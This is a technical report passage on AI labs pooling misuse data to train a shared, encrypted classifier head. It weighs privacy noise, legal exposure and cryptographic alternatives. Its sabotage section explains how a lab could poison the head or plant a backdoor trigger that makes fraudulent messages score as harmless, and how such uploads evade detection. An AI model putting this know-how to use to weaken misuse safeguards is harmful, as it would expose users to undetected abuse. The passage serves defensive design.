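Kanpak and colleagues cite results from FedAUXfdp, a method that merges models once and protects them with differential privacy instead of encryption. The table lists the method's accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 alongside the limit on detection that follows from the definition of differential privacy, ignoring $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible detection rate at 0.1% false positives | Accuracy lost |
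|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 2.9 points |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 41.3 points |
| 0.01 | 0.10% | 62.6 points |

Kanpak and colleagues argue that differential privacy constrains attackers only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.69, where accuracy starts to suffer. They bound the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which can never exceed 1, so their bound rules nothing out at $\varepsilon = 1$, where it is above 1. This seems too pessimistic. At the same $\varepsilon$, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of the training examples, which is very little, and that protection lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

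The labs should expect the noise added for differential privacy to reduce accuracy more for rare classes. In HE-OFT's merge, the server divides each class's weighted sum by the number of cases in that class. Noise of 6 in each sum would shift a fraud weight by about 0.004, because there are 1,400 fraud cases, but a biology weight by 0.1, because there are only 60 biology cases. Tobaben and colleagues say the effect of differential privacy is often negligible with a good pretrained model and tens of thousands of examples per class, but the biology class has far fewer.

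#### One message, one user or one lab

The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each message is a record, the guarantee limits what anyone can learn about one message. For a user with 20 messages in the training data, the limit is $20\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ that is 10, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer rules out near-certain detection. Misuse data would often have this problem, because one operation can produce thousands of similar conversations.

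To protect users, a lab has to limit how much each person's messages, taken together, can influence the classifier, for example by using only a few messages from each account. It also has to recognise when several accounts belong to the same person. The labs could put fewer innocent people at risk by filling the "none" class with synthetic messages or messages from users who have agreed, although the classifier might then raise more false alarms on real traffic.

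Protecting a whole lab would require far more noise. In the subtraction example, the average weight is 0.30 with lab A and 0.175 without it. To hide whether lab A took part, the noise would have to mask differences like this 0.125 in thousands of weights at once, which would destroy most of what the classifier learned. With only five labs, the group can protect individual messages and perhaps individual users. If a lab also wants to hide what kinds of misuse it sees, the head probably has to stay encrypted.

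## What happens if a lab contributes bad data?

A lab can follow the protocol exactly and still upload a harmful classifier head. Encryption hides the upload from the server and the other labs, so nobody can check it for mistakes, poor labels or deliberate damage. Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge that a crafted upload can bias HE-OFT's shared head. Their proof about malicious labs covers only privacy, not the classifier's correctness.

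### Mistakes, free riding and sabotage

The most likely problem is an honest disagreement about labels. Suppose lab A labels phishing as a cyberattack and lab B labels it as fraud. Training might raise a phishing-related weight in the cyberattack head by 0.8 at lab A and lower it by 0.8 at lab B. If lab A has 400 cyberattack cases and lab B has 250, the average change, weighted by case count, is (320 − 200) / 650, or about 0.18. The merged head matches neither lab's policy and gives inconclusive scores for phishing.

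Carelessness can do more damage than disagreement. A busy lab might use its automated filter's flags as labels without reviewing them, or count individual messages while the other labs count cases. In the five-lab design, lab E has 10 of the 60 biology cases. If it instead counted 200 near-identical messages from those cases, its share of the influence on the biology weights would rise from about 17% to 80%.

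A free rider is a lab that wants the classifier without reviewing cases or risking their exposure. A lab that openly reports zero cases for a class does no harm, because HE-OFT gives it no influence on that class. But if membership required a minimum contribution, a lab might invent a count and upload the starting weights unchanged, which would dilute what the other labs had learned.

A competitor could also have reasons for sabotage. If the shared classifier raised more false alarms, rivals would turn away paying customers. A blind spot would let a favoured group of users continue misusing the models unnoticed. A lab could also have a milder, selfish motive. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes participants that push a shared model to favour their own data, and a lab might do this to get fewer false alarms on its own products.

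The table shows how much these actions could change one biology weight. When all the labs were honest, training raised the weight by 0.8 at lab A (30 cases), 0.5 at lab C (20 cases) and 0.2 at lab E (10 cases).

| What happens | Merged change |
|---|---|
| All labs are honest | 0.60 |
| Lab D invents 60 cases and uploads no change | 0.30 |
| Lab E uploads −5 instead of 0.2 | −0.27 |
| Lab D claims all its 750 examples are biology cases and uploads −1 | −0.88 |

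The last row is possible because HE-OFT keeps the class counts encrypted and includes no proof that they are true.

An honest lab can also contribute bad data. Offenders write the messages in its logs, so they could poison the data by planting examples that they expect reviewers to mislabel. Model poisoning, in which a participant alters the upload itself, is more powerful than data poisoning because the upload doesn't have to come from training on any data.

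### Why bad uploads can look normal

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes attacks that make the model worse overall from backdoors, which cause specific mistakes. A model with a backdoor performs well on ordinary inputs and goes wrong only when the input contains a trigger (*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, 2025). For a misuse classifier, the trigger might be an unusual phrase that makes a fraudulent message score as harmless.

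A linear head has some room for hidden behaviour, though less than a deep network. There are probably combinations of its 4,096 features that ordinary messages almost never produce, and a large weight on one of these combinations would change almost no everyday labels.

Outlier detection can miss poisoned updates even when the server can read the uploads. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews attacks that keep each weight within the range of the honest updates, and others that keep the whole update about as far from the honest updates as those are from one another. Several attackers can also split a trigger between them, which makes it harder to find.

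Merging only once prevents an attacker from waiting until the honest updates have become small and then inserting a backdoor, as they could in training with many rounds. But it also leaves no later rounds in which honest labs could dilute the damage.

### Helen: holding each party to its data

*Helen* (Zheng, Popa and colleagues, 2019) addresses a similar problem among banks. Two large North American banks wanted to detect money laundering across institutions but told the researchers they were not comfortable relying on competitors to behave. Helen protects an honest party's data even if all the other parties are malicious, and it detects departures from the agreed computation.

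It trains linear models that minimise squared error. It uses Paillier encryption instead of CKKS. Paillier can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. Decryption requires every party.

Each party first condenses its data into two summaries. If $X$ contains the features and $y$ the labels, these are

$$A = (X^{T}X + \rho I)^{-1}, \qquad b = X^{T}y,$$

where $\rho$ is a public constant. Suppose a party has two examples with one feature each, 1 and 2, and labels 1 and 3. With $\rho = 1$, $A$ is 1/(1 + 4 + 1) = 1/6 and $b$ is 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7.

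The lab encrypts the summaries and sends them to everyone. A Paillier ciphertext can decrypt to only one value, so this commits the lab to its numbers. The lab also attaches zero-knowledge proofs that it knows the numbers and that $A$ and $b$ have the required form.

Training then alternates between local and joint steps. Each party computes

$$w_i = A_i\bigl(b_i + \rho\,(z - u_i)\bigr),$$

where $z$ is the encrypted shared model and $u_i$ tracks how far the party's own weights have differed from it. In the example, the first step gives 7/6, or 1.17, because $z$ and $u_i$ start at zero. The party must prove that it used the committed $A$ and $b$. It cannot swap the 7 for another number halfway through. The parties combine their results using SPDZ, a general protocol for secure computation that detects tampering, and decrypt the model together after ten rounds.

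But if the party had labelled its second example −3 from the beginning, $b$ would be −5, the first step would give −0.83, and every proof would still pass. Zheng and colleagues say that Helen does not prevent poisoning. A party can also stop the computation by leaving, and some parties may never receive the final model if others misbehave.

Helen trained a model in under three hours on data from four parties, each with 100,000 examples and 90 features. Zheng and colleagues estimated that a standard training method with the same level of protection would take three months. They extrapolated much of that figure because the computation was too large to compile. Helen's prediction errors matched those of ordinary training on the pooled data.

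The labs could not apply Helen directly to a modern backbone's features. Its main summary grows from 8,100 entries with 90 features to about 16.8 million with 4,096, and some of the work grows with the cube of the number of features. Helen also doesn't support logistic regression, although labs could fit a squared-error model to labels of 0 and 1. The labs would probably get more use from Helen's idea of a commitment, which would let an auditor later compare a lab's upload with the records it was supposed to come from.

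### Proving that an upload is within bounds

Labs could also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the values in their uploads stay within set limits. According to *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), several earlier systems, including ELSA, EIFFeL and ACORN, enforce such limits on participants' updates. Kanpak and colleagues suggest the same for HE-OFT but leave it to future work.

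If no weight may change by more than 1, Lab E could upload only −1 instead of −5. The merged biology weight would then change by (24 + 10 − 10) / 60 = 0.40, which is still wrong but has the right sign.

The labs have to limit the counts as well. Lab D's attack in the last row of the table already stays within the limit of 1, and Lab D could still prove that its class counts add up to its public total of 750. If the labs also capped each lab at 30 biology cases, the same attack would leave a change of (36 − 30) / 90, or about 0.07, which would still erase most of what the other labs learned.

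Such a proof cannot establish that a conversation really concerned a biological weapon, because it covers only the numbers that the lab supplied.

### Robust averaging on encrypted numbers

Robust averaging tries to ignore harmful updates without knowing who sent them. Kasyap and colleagues implemented several methods, including these three:

- Trimmed mean sorts the participants' values for each weight, discards the highest and lowest, and averages the rest.
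- Krum measures the distances between updates and keeps only the one closest to its nearest neighbours.
- FLTrust compares each update with one trained on a small trusted dataset and gives more influence to those that point in a similar direction.

All of these are easy to compute on unencrypted numbers, but trimmed mean and Krum require sorting, which is slow under CKKS. *ByzSFL* (2025), which combines zero-knowledge proofs with robust federated learning, notes that standard CKKS does not support range comparisons, so programs must approximate them with polynomials, as described earlier.

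PRoVeFL avoids most of this work by using several servers. Each participant encrypts its update and multiplies it by the same encrypted random number. The servers process these ciphertexts, then decrypt the results together. If the values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 and the random number is 7, the servers obtain 1.4, 2.1 and 5.6. They can sort these without access to the original values. The updates are meant to stay private unless all the servers collude.

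Kasyap and colleagues tested the system with different numbers of parameters, participants and servers. They report that it ran up to 10 times faster than ELSA and up to 100 times faster than Prio, another earlier system.

It would be risky for rival labs to run those servers themselves. A lab that knows its own value is 0.2 and sees it appear as 1.4 can work out that the multiplier is 7, and then recover every other lab's value. Outside operators would be safer if none of them worked with a lab.

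For five labs that merge once, even doing the comparisons entirely under encryption might be practical. Each comparison in HE-OFT takes about ten refreshes, and each refresh takes roughly 23 seconds on one core. A four-class head with 768 features fits in one ciphertext, so a single comparison covers every weight for a pair of labs. Five labs make ten pairs, so all the comparisons would take about 40 minutes. This is a rough estimate, and Kanpak and colleagues still call robust averaging on encrypted contributions an open challenge.

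The bigger problem is that robust averaging discounts unusual contributions, which are what the labs are pooling their data to learn from. Suppose labs B and D have no biology cases, so their training lowers the biology weight by 0.6 each. The five changes to that weight are then −0.6, −0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Trimmed mean discards one −0.6 and the 0.8 and averages the rest to get 0.03, whereas HE-OFT's weighting would give 0.60.

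The labs could restrict trimming to those with biology cases, but there are only three. If lab E uploaded −5, trimming would leave lab C's reasonable value of 0.5. With only one or two such labs, there would be no majority to identify the liar. Krum would be worse, since it keeps one lab's head and discards the other four. FLTrust could use synthetic examples as its trusted data, but it would give little weight to a lab whose real cases looked nothing like the synthetic ones.

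### Testing the merged classifier

A shared test on held-back examples can catch a general loss of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to identify parties that do not contribute useful data. With five labs, the server could prepare one merge that includes every lab and five that each leave out one lab, then test all six. HE-OFT's existing test takes 400 seconds for two heads with five parties and four classes, so testing six heads would take about 20 minutes.

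If lab E's contribution lowers the score, the data may be poisoned, lab E may label phishing differently, or its genuine cases may be unlike any in the test. The test examples also come from the labs, so a saboteur could mislabel those too. Publishing the six scores for each class would also reveal something about which labs have which cases.

Testing would probably not reveal a narrow trigger. If the trigger occurs in one message in 100,000, a test on 10,000 messages has only about a 10% chance of including it, and a single error would not stand out.

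Labs that decrypt the head can also measure false alarms on their own traffic, look for unusually large weights and train the head further on data they trust. However, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* notes that some backdoors survive further training. It is safer to let the shared classifier add flags but never cancel those from a lab's own systems. A trigger that hides a message from the shared classifier would then leave the lab no worse off than before it joined.

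### Finding out privately whether joining would help

A lab might first want evidence that its partners' data are worth having. *Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for two antivirus companies. The first has a malware classifier and a set of test examples. The second offers more training data but does not want to reveal its labels, which took experts a long time to produce.

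The second company encrypts only the labels of its examples and sends the features unencrypted, so the first company can do most of the training on unencrypted numbers. For an example with one feature of 0.5, a predicted probability of 0.7 and a secret label $y$, the gradient is (0.7 − $y$) × 0.5, or 0.35 − $0.5y$. The first company calculates the 0.35 directly and computes only $0.5y$ under encryption.

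To continue training, the first company needs to read the total for each batch. It adds encrypted noise from the second company and a random mask of its own to the encrypted total, and the second company decrypts the result. The first company then removes its mask but not the noise. The noise provides label differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single label.

Asghar and colleagues tried this on Drebin, a collection of 16,680 Android apps, some of them malware. The first company had 1% of the apps for training, the second had 69%, and the other 30% were for testing.

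| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First company alone | 85.7% |
| Both datasets, no protection | 94.7% |
| Private test, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 92.4% |
| Private test, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 88.6% |
| Private test, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 70.1% |

Their $\varepsilon$ is defined differently from the one given earlier, so the values are not directly comparable, but a smaller value still means more noise. At 0.5, the first company can see that the data help, while the second withholds most of the benefit until they sign an agreement. At 0.1, the noise makes a valuable partnership look harmful. Each run took about 23 hours on a desktop processor, not counting the time to encrypt the noise, which the second company could do in advance.

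The test assumes that both companies follow the protocol. The second company could still lie about how it produced its labels without being caught, as long as it supplied the same labels later. Labels made without any expertise can appear to help if the first company's data contain too few examples of one class. If the first company's data are representative and the test set is split evenly between two classes, the chance that such labels raise accuracy by at least $\delta$ is at most $e^{-2m\delta^2}$, where $m$ is the number of test examples. For a gain of five percentage points, this bound is 0.7% with 1,000 examples but 82% with 40. A test on a few dozen biology cases could therefore rule out chance only if the gain were large.

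AI labs could not use this protocol on private conversations, because the openly shared features would reveal roughly what users wrote. They could instead run a trial merge with HE-OFT, test the merged head while it is still encrypted, and decrypt only the number of mistakes it made. Each lab would compare that number with its own classifier's. If the merged head did better, the labs would decrypt the same ciphertext they had tested, so no lab could change its contribution after the test.

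## Does encrypting the logs settle the legal questions?

Encryption limits who can read the labs' data, but much of the law on a joint classifier depends on who decides to use the data and what the labs agree with one another. Europe's main law on using people's data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. It applies to labs anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU.

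### Is an encrypted contribution personal data?

The leading case is EDPS v SRB, which the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, decided in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, collected comments from its former shareholders and creditors. The agency passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without first telling the people who had written them. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that collected them but not for one that has no way to identify the people.

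That principle is now settled, but it is still unclear how it applies to a shared encryption key. Deloitte could read the comments, while lab B could not read an encrypted contribution from lab A. However, lab B would hold one of the key shares, and Deloitte had no part of the list that linked codes to names.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied the judgment to the GDPR in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a person is identifiable if an organisation could identify them using decryption that other parties control, provided those parties are reasonably likely to help. The quorum therefore matters legally as well as technically. The table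 applies the draft to an encrypted query, which contains the features of one user's message.

| Who holds lab A's encrypted query | Personal data for them? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Yes | Lab A has the original message |
| A cloud company that runs the server for lab A | Yes | Regulators judge a contractor from its client's point of view |
| Lab B, with a quorum of five | Probably not | Decryption needs lab A's help |
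| Lab B, with a quorum of three | Uncertain | Labs B, C and D could decrypt it together |

In the uncertain case, the labs would point to their contract, which would surely ban secret decryption. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one, because the parties can change or ignore it, and accepts it only as a supplement to technical protection. The labs could reply that secret decryption would also break the law. Regulators generally assume that people obey the law, but they drop that assumption when evidence shows a real risk, for example that the gains from cheating outweigh the penalties. The EDPB also warns against relying on an organisation's lack of motive, which competitors would have trouble arguing anyway.

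The draft also requires organisations to consider whether someone could break the encryption. HE-OFT's measured version would do badly on this requirement because it is vulnerable to the repeated-query attack, so adding the stronger noise and the duplicate check would also help the labs' legal position.

Lab B might still have duties under the GDPR even if the ciphertexts are not personal data in its hands. The law places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. In an earlier case about a German education company, the Court of Justice held that an organisation can be a joint controller of data it cannot access. Five labs that together choose the classes, the backbone and the purpose of a classifier could well be joint controllers of at least part of the training, however strong the encryption. Joint control seems a bigger obstacle than the legal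 status of the ciphertexts.

#### Possible changes to the definition

*Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes how the debate about what counts as personal data has intensified since the judgment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the wording that National Law Review quotes, information would not become personal for one organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that this would narrow the definition further than the Court had.

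The member states have since rejected the new definition of personal data. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a September draft that kept the existing definition and added that coded data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The governments also kept the existing definition in the negotiating position they agreed in October, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so labs should plan around the current law.

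### Is the finished classifier personal data?

A classifier head is not anonymous merely because it is a list of numbers. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting a person's training data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. This must hold for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion guides regulators, but courts could take a different view.

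Kanpak and colleagues' membership tests on the merged heads would help the labs here, but the results are averages, and the EDPB asks about every individual. The labs would have to test the most exposed records separately, especially those in the rare classes.

The draft guidelines contain an example close to the subtraction attack. A company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total and reports that a team of five of them costs €480,000, so anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Four labs could subtract their own contributions from the merged head in the same way, leaving lab A's head. That head describes many users, unless one user supplied most of a class. Lab E's ten biology cases, for instance, might all come from a single customer. Requiring a minimum number of users per class would reduce this risk.

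The EDPB also suggests checking whether an inference about someone comes from that person's data by producing the result again without their records and seeing whether the inference still works. Differential privacy limits how much the two results can differ. A lab that applied it per user, with a small enough $\varepsilon$, would have a strong argument that its head is anonymous.

If the head is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the head itself, although it still applies to the messages a lab screens with it. According to the EDPB, unlawful training would then not make later use of the model unlawful. If the head is not anonymous, each lab that uses it should first make an appropriate check that the others trained lawfully. Encryption makes this check harder because lab B cannot inspect lab A's examples, so lab B would have to rely on lab A's documentation or an independent auditor.

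### Permission to train on the logs

Lab A trains its own head on readable logs, so it needs a legal basis for that step whatever it encrypts later. The most likely one is legitimate interest, which allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if it passes three tests:

- The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives better threat detection in an information system as an example, and the interest may be another organisation's, so protecting a competitor's service could count.
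- The use must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim.
- People's own interests and rights must not outweigh it.

Necessity may be the hardest legal test for a shared misuse classifier to meet. Anthropic already trains weapons classifiers on synthetic examples, so a regulator could reasonably ask why the labs need real conversations. The encrypted count of missed cases described earlier would help the labs answer that question for each class.

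The balance of interests depends partly on what users can reasonably expect. People who talk to a chatbot may expect its developer to look for abuse, but they are less likely to expect their conversations to help train a classifier for its competitors. Encryption should count in the labs' favour, but only to the extent that it goes beyond the security the GDPR already requires.

Misuse logs also contain data that the GDPR especially protects. Users discuss their health and politics, and processing that data requires an additional exemption. The GDPR also restricts how private organisations use data about criminal offences, which may include a label such as "fraud" on someone's account. The governments' October position would let developers use sensitive data to train AI models under added safeguards, but it is only a proposal.

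#### What the labs have told users

The Court of Justice also ruled in EDPS v SRB that an organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the data are personal for that organisation when it collects them. The Single Resolution Board therefore had to mention Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify the people concerned. By the same reasoning, a lab that plans to send encrypted queries to a shared server should tell its users beforehand, even if no recipient can read the queries.

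The GDPR may also restrict the use of old logs, because an organisation can use data only for the purposes for which it collected them and for compatible ones. Detecting misuse of a lab's own service is probably compatible with running that service. Training a classifier for four other companies is more doubtful, so a cautious lab would start with logs it collected after changing its privacy notice.

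What a lab can use also depends on the customer's contract:

- **Consumer accounts:** the lab is usually the controller, so it can rely on legitimate interest if its notice and terms cover the new purpose.
- **Business accounts:** the lab often handles data on the customer's instructions and would normally need the customer's agreement to use them for a purpose of its own.
- **Customer-held logs:** under the Anthropic arrangement that Pogorelec describes, the customer would have to take part in the training or release examples.
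- **Zero data retention:** the provider has nothing to contribute later. It could in principle update a classifier while it handles a request, but customers who paid for zero retention might well object.

These limits would bias the training data, because the classifier would learn least from the customers who had taken most care to hide.

#### Deletion requests

Users can ask a lab to delete their data, and the lab normally has a month to respond. It can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim. If the lab has to delete a conversation, the finished head can stay as it is, provided it is anonymous. Otherwise, the lab may have to retrain its own head and repeat the merge. The encrypted division takes only seconds, but all the labs in the quorum have to take part.

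Deletion is easier if the head stays encrypted, because the server can replace a single copy. If the labs have decrypted it, every lab has to delete its old version, and none can verify that the others have done so. A lab that kept the old version could compare it with the new one to look for traces of the person who asked to be forgotten. Combining several deletions in one monthly update would make those traces harder to find.

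### Could a shared classifier break competition law?

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, and they would probably treat a joint misuse classifier this way. The table applies these principles to parts of the five-lab design.

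| Part of the project | Possible objection | Does encryption help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting examples per class | Reveals rivals' customers and traffic | Yes, if the group decrypts only totals |
| Agreeing on what the labels mean | Could turn into a common policy on what to sell | No |
| Agreeing to block the same requests | Labs stop competing on what they allow | No |
| Banning the same customers | Resembles a boycott | No |
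| Admitting only large labs | Leaves smaller rivals with worse protection | No |

Encryption therefore helps mainly with the exchange of information. Even there, the protection is incomplete, because HE-OFT publishes each lab's total number of examples, which ranges from 310 to 1,550 in the five-lab design. If each lab contributed harmless messages in proportion to its traffic, the totals would show the labs' relative sizes. The labs could avoid this by agreeing to contribute a fixed number of harmless messages each.

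A lawsuit from September 2026 shows how someone might challenge coordination between labs. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four people who pay for chatbots sued the four companies in a federal court in California and asked to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their case rests mostly on public statements from September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation across the industry and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

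The plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They accept that each company may slow down by itself or ask Congress or the White House for regulation. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and a misuse classifier is a narrower project than a slowdown. But the labs sharing a classifier would have a written agreement, so opponents would not need to infer one from public statements. A security researcher whom the classifier wrongly flagged at all five labs could argue that the agreement had made every subscription less useful.

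The labs would face the least legal risk if they shared the classifier but made every decision about its use separately. Each would set its own threshold, choose whether to block or review a message, and keep those choices from the others. This favours decrypting the classifier's head, because an encrypted HE-OFT classifier gives the labs only the winning label. They would then all apply the same cut-off, although each could still decide what to do next. Keeping the head encrypted therefore protects users' data better but gives the labs less independence.

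Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between labs, or at least enabled them. The labs could also ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan.

### Does any law protect the sharing?

Companies share less information if they fear that doing so will expose them to penalties or lawsuits, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains. The Forum wants clearer legal protection and warns against rules under which sharing would trigger a duty to report incidents to the government. Such a rule could matter for a joint classifier if a test on pooled cases revealed serious misuse that a lab had missed.

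The Forum's agreement lets members use the information they receive only for safety and security, including improving systems that detect misuse, so a joint classifier fits the permitted uses. The agreement might not cover a fraud class, because shared information has to concern one of the agreement's three categories of risk. The Forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so a project with SpaceXAI would need a separate contract. The Forum designed the agreement with antitrust compliance in mind, but a private agreement cannot give its members immunity from antitrust law.

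The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest thing to immunity in US law. It protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of a cyber threat, or defensive measures against one, and it exempts this sharing from antitrust law. Companies must first remove personal information not directly related to the threat.

The labs could argue that the cyberattack part of a classifier is a defensive measure under the Act. Fraud and biological harm would mostly fall outside the Act, which concerns threats to information systems. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, and much chatbot misuse is of this kind. The labs could improve their chances of protection by training a separate cyberattack classifier, but a court might still reject the argument.

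The Act could also lapse. Its current extension ends on December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Act has lapsed several times in two years, and a House spending bill would extend it only briefly, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

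If the Act lapses, it still protects sharing that took place while it was in force. A group that merged its heads once would therefore be less exposed to a lapse than one that sent encrypted queries to a shared server every day.

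## How does it compare with other ways of pooling evidence?

The five labs could also pool their evidence without homomorphic encryption. Some alternatives also compute on hidden data, and others rely on trusted hardware, a trusted institution or material that is safe to share openly.

### Adding numbers behind masks

Secure aggregation lets a group learn the sum of its members' numbers without seeing the individual numbers. Each pair of members secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the total.

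In the earlier biology example, the changes weighted by case count were 24 for lab A, 10 for lab C and 2 for lab E. Suppose A and C share the mask 500, A and E share 120, and C and E share 310. This example omits labs B and D, which have no biology cases, to keep the sums short.

| Lab | Own number | Masks | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | +500, +120 | 644 |
| C | 10 | −500, +310 | −180 |
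| E | 2 | −120, −310 | −428 |

The published numbers add up to 36. Real systems work modulo a large number, which makes each masked value look completely random. The labs can add up their case counts the same way to get 60, and 36 / 60 = 0.6, the same merged change that HE-OFT would produce.

The labs now know both 36 and 60, but decrypting HE-OFT's merged head would show them only the 0.6. The extra disclosure is small, because four colluding labs could already narrow lab A's case count to a short list. With masks, there is also no long-lived secret key that an attacker could recover from decrypted results.

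If a member drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel. In SecAgg, the best-known protocol of this kind, the server must then collect pieces of the missing member's secrets from the other members. *DisAgg* (2026) identifies this step as SecAgg's main drawback in large groups. A group of five labs could start again instead.

*Secure Sum Outperforms Homomorphic Encryption in (Current) Collaborative Deep Learning* (Boer and Kramer, 2020) argued that researchers were using homomorphic encryption where a simpler secure sum would do. It tested a method closely related to masking, in which each party splits its numbers into random pieces and sends them to the others. With ten parties and 109,386 weights, one training step took 0.46 seconds with this method, 2.18 and 5.61 seconds with two homomorphic methods, and 0.07 seconds without protection. However, the homomorphic times came from other researchers'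 publications, and neither method used threshold CKKS.

Newer measurements suggest the gap hardly matters for a classifier head. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues averaged 16.4 million numbers from 32 participants in 53 seconds of computing using threshold CKKS with full smudging noise, and in about 6 seconds using their lighter protocol. The time grows with the number of ciphertexts, so a head with 40,970 numbers would take less than 0.2 seconds even with threshold CKKS. In *MOSAIC-FL* (2026), threshold CKKS lengthened a training round for an image network from 10.56 to 17.30 seconds.

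Masking still needs fewer messages than threshold encryption. With masking, five parties send 5 messages in one stage for each sum, by the count in *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026). Threshold encryption with a quorum of five takes 15 messages in three stages. This favours masking when training runs for hundreds of rounds, but only slightly when the labs need a single merge.

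Masks can only produce sums. As *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* points out, threshold encryption can also compute medians and other averages that resist bad contributions. It can also keep the result encrypted for further computation.

### Splitting the computation among servers

Secret sharing can handle any computation, not just sums. It splits every number into random pieces and gives one piece to each of several servers. Modulo 10,007, the number 6 might become 4,210 and 5,803, and neither piece alone reveals anything about 6. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds the pieces it holds.

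For multiplication, the servers need hidden random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $ab$, which they prepare in advance. To multiply $x$ and $y$, they reveal only the differences $x-a$ and $y-b$, then compute pieces of

$$xy = ab + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b).$$

With $x = 6$, $y = 7$, $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, both differences are 4 and the result is 6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42. The differences reveal nothing about $x$ and $y$ as long as the servers use fresh random numbers each time. Every multiplication requires an exchange of messages, and a comparison requires several.

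The labs could run the servers themselves. Gade, Buddhavarapu and colleagues (2022) explain in *MPC-based machine learning* that every piece is needed to recover the data, so the protection would resemble that of a quorum of five. They work at Meta, which was developing the method to train advertising models on data from several companies. They also cite an early use outside machine learning, in which Danish farmers bid for sugar beet contracts without revealing their bids.

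*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compares CKKS with two kinds of secret sharing for classifying 128-token texts with BERT-Base, a transformer about the size of RoBERTa-base. One kind, function secret sharing, prepares large single-use keys in advance so that the servers exchange fewer messages later. The times below are per text and include this preparation.

| Connection between the two servers | Standard secret sharing | Function secret sharing | CKKS |
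|---|---|---|---|
| Same building | 9.1 s | 24 s | 149 s |
| Long distance (70 ms round trip) | 187 s | 55 s | 149 s |
| Long distance, 128 texts at a time | about 7 s | about 24 s | 149 s |

The CKKS times are estimates because the model did not fit in the GPU's memory. CKKS did better with a two-layer transformer, taking 4 seconds per text, while over the long-distance connection standard secret sharing took 32 seconds and function secret sharing took 6.2. The keys for function secret sharing can also take up a lot of storage, about 3.8 terabytes for classifying 25,600 small images.

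*A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (Taubert, Skuta and Lorünser, 2026) found a similar division. Homomorphic encryption was up to 17 times as fast for linear regression. But applying ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to 32 values took 8.1 seconds with homomorphic encryption and 0.05 seconds with secret sharing. The paper used TFHE, a different homomorphic scheme from CKKS, so the exact ratios do not carry over.

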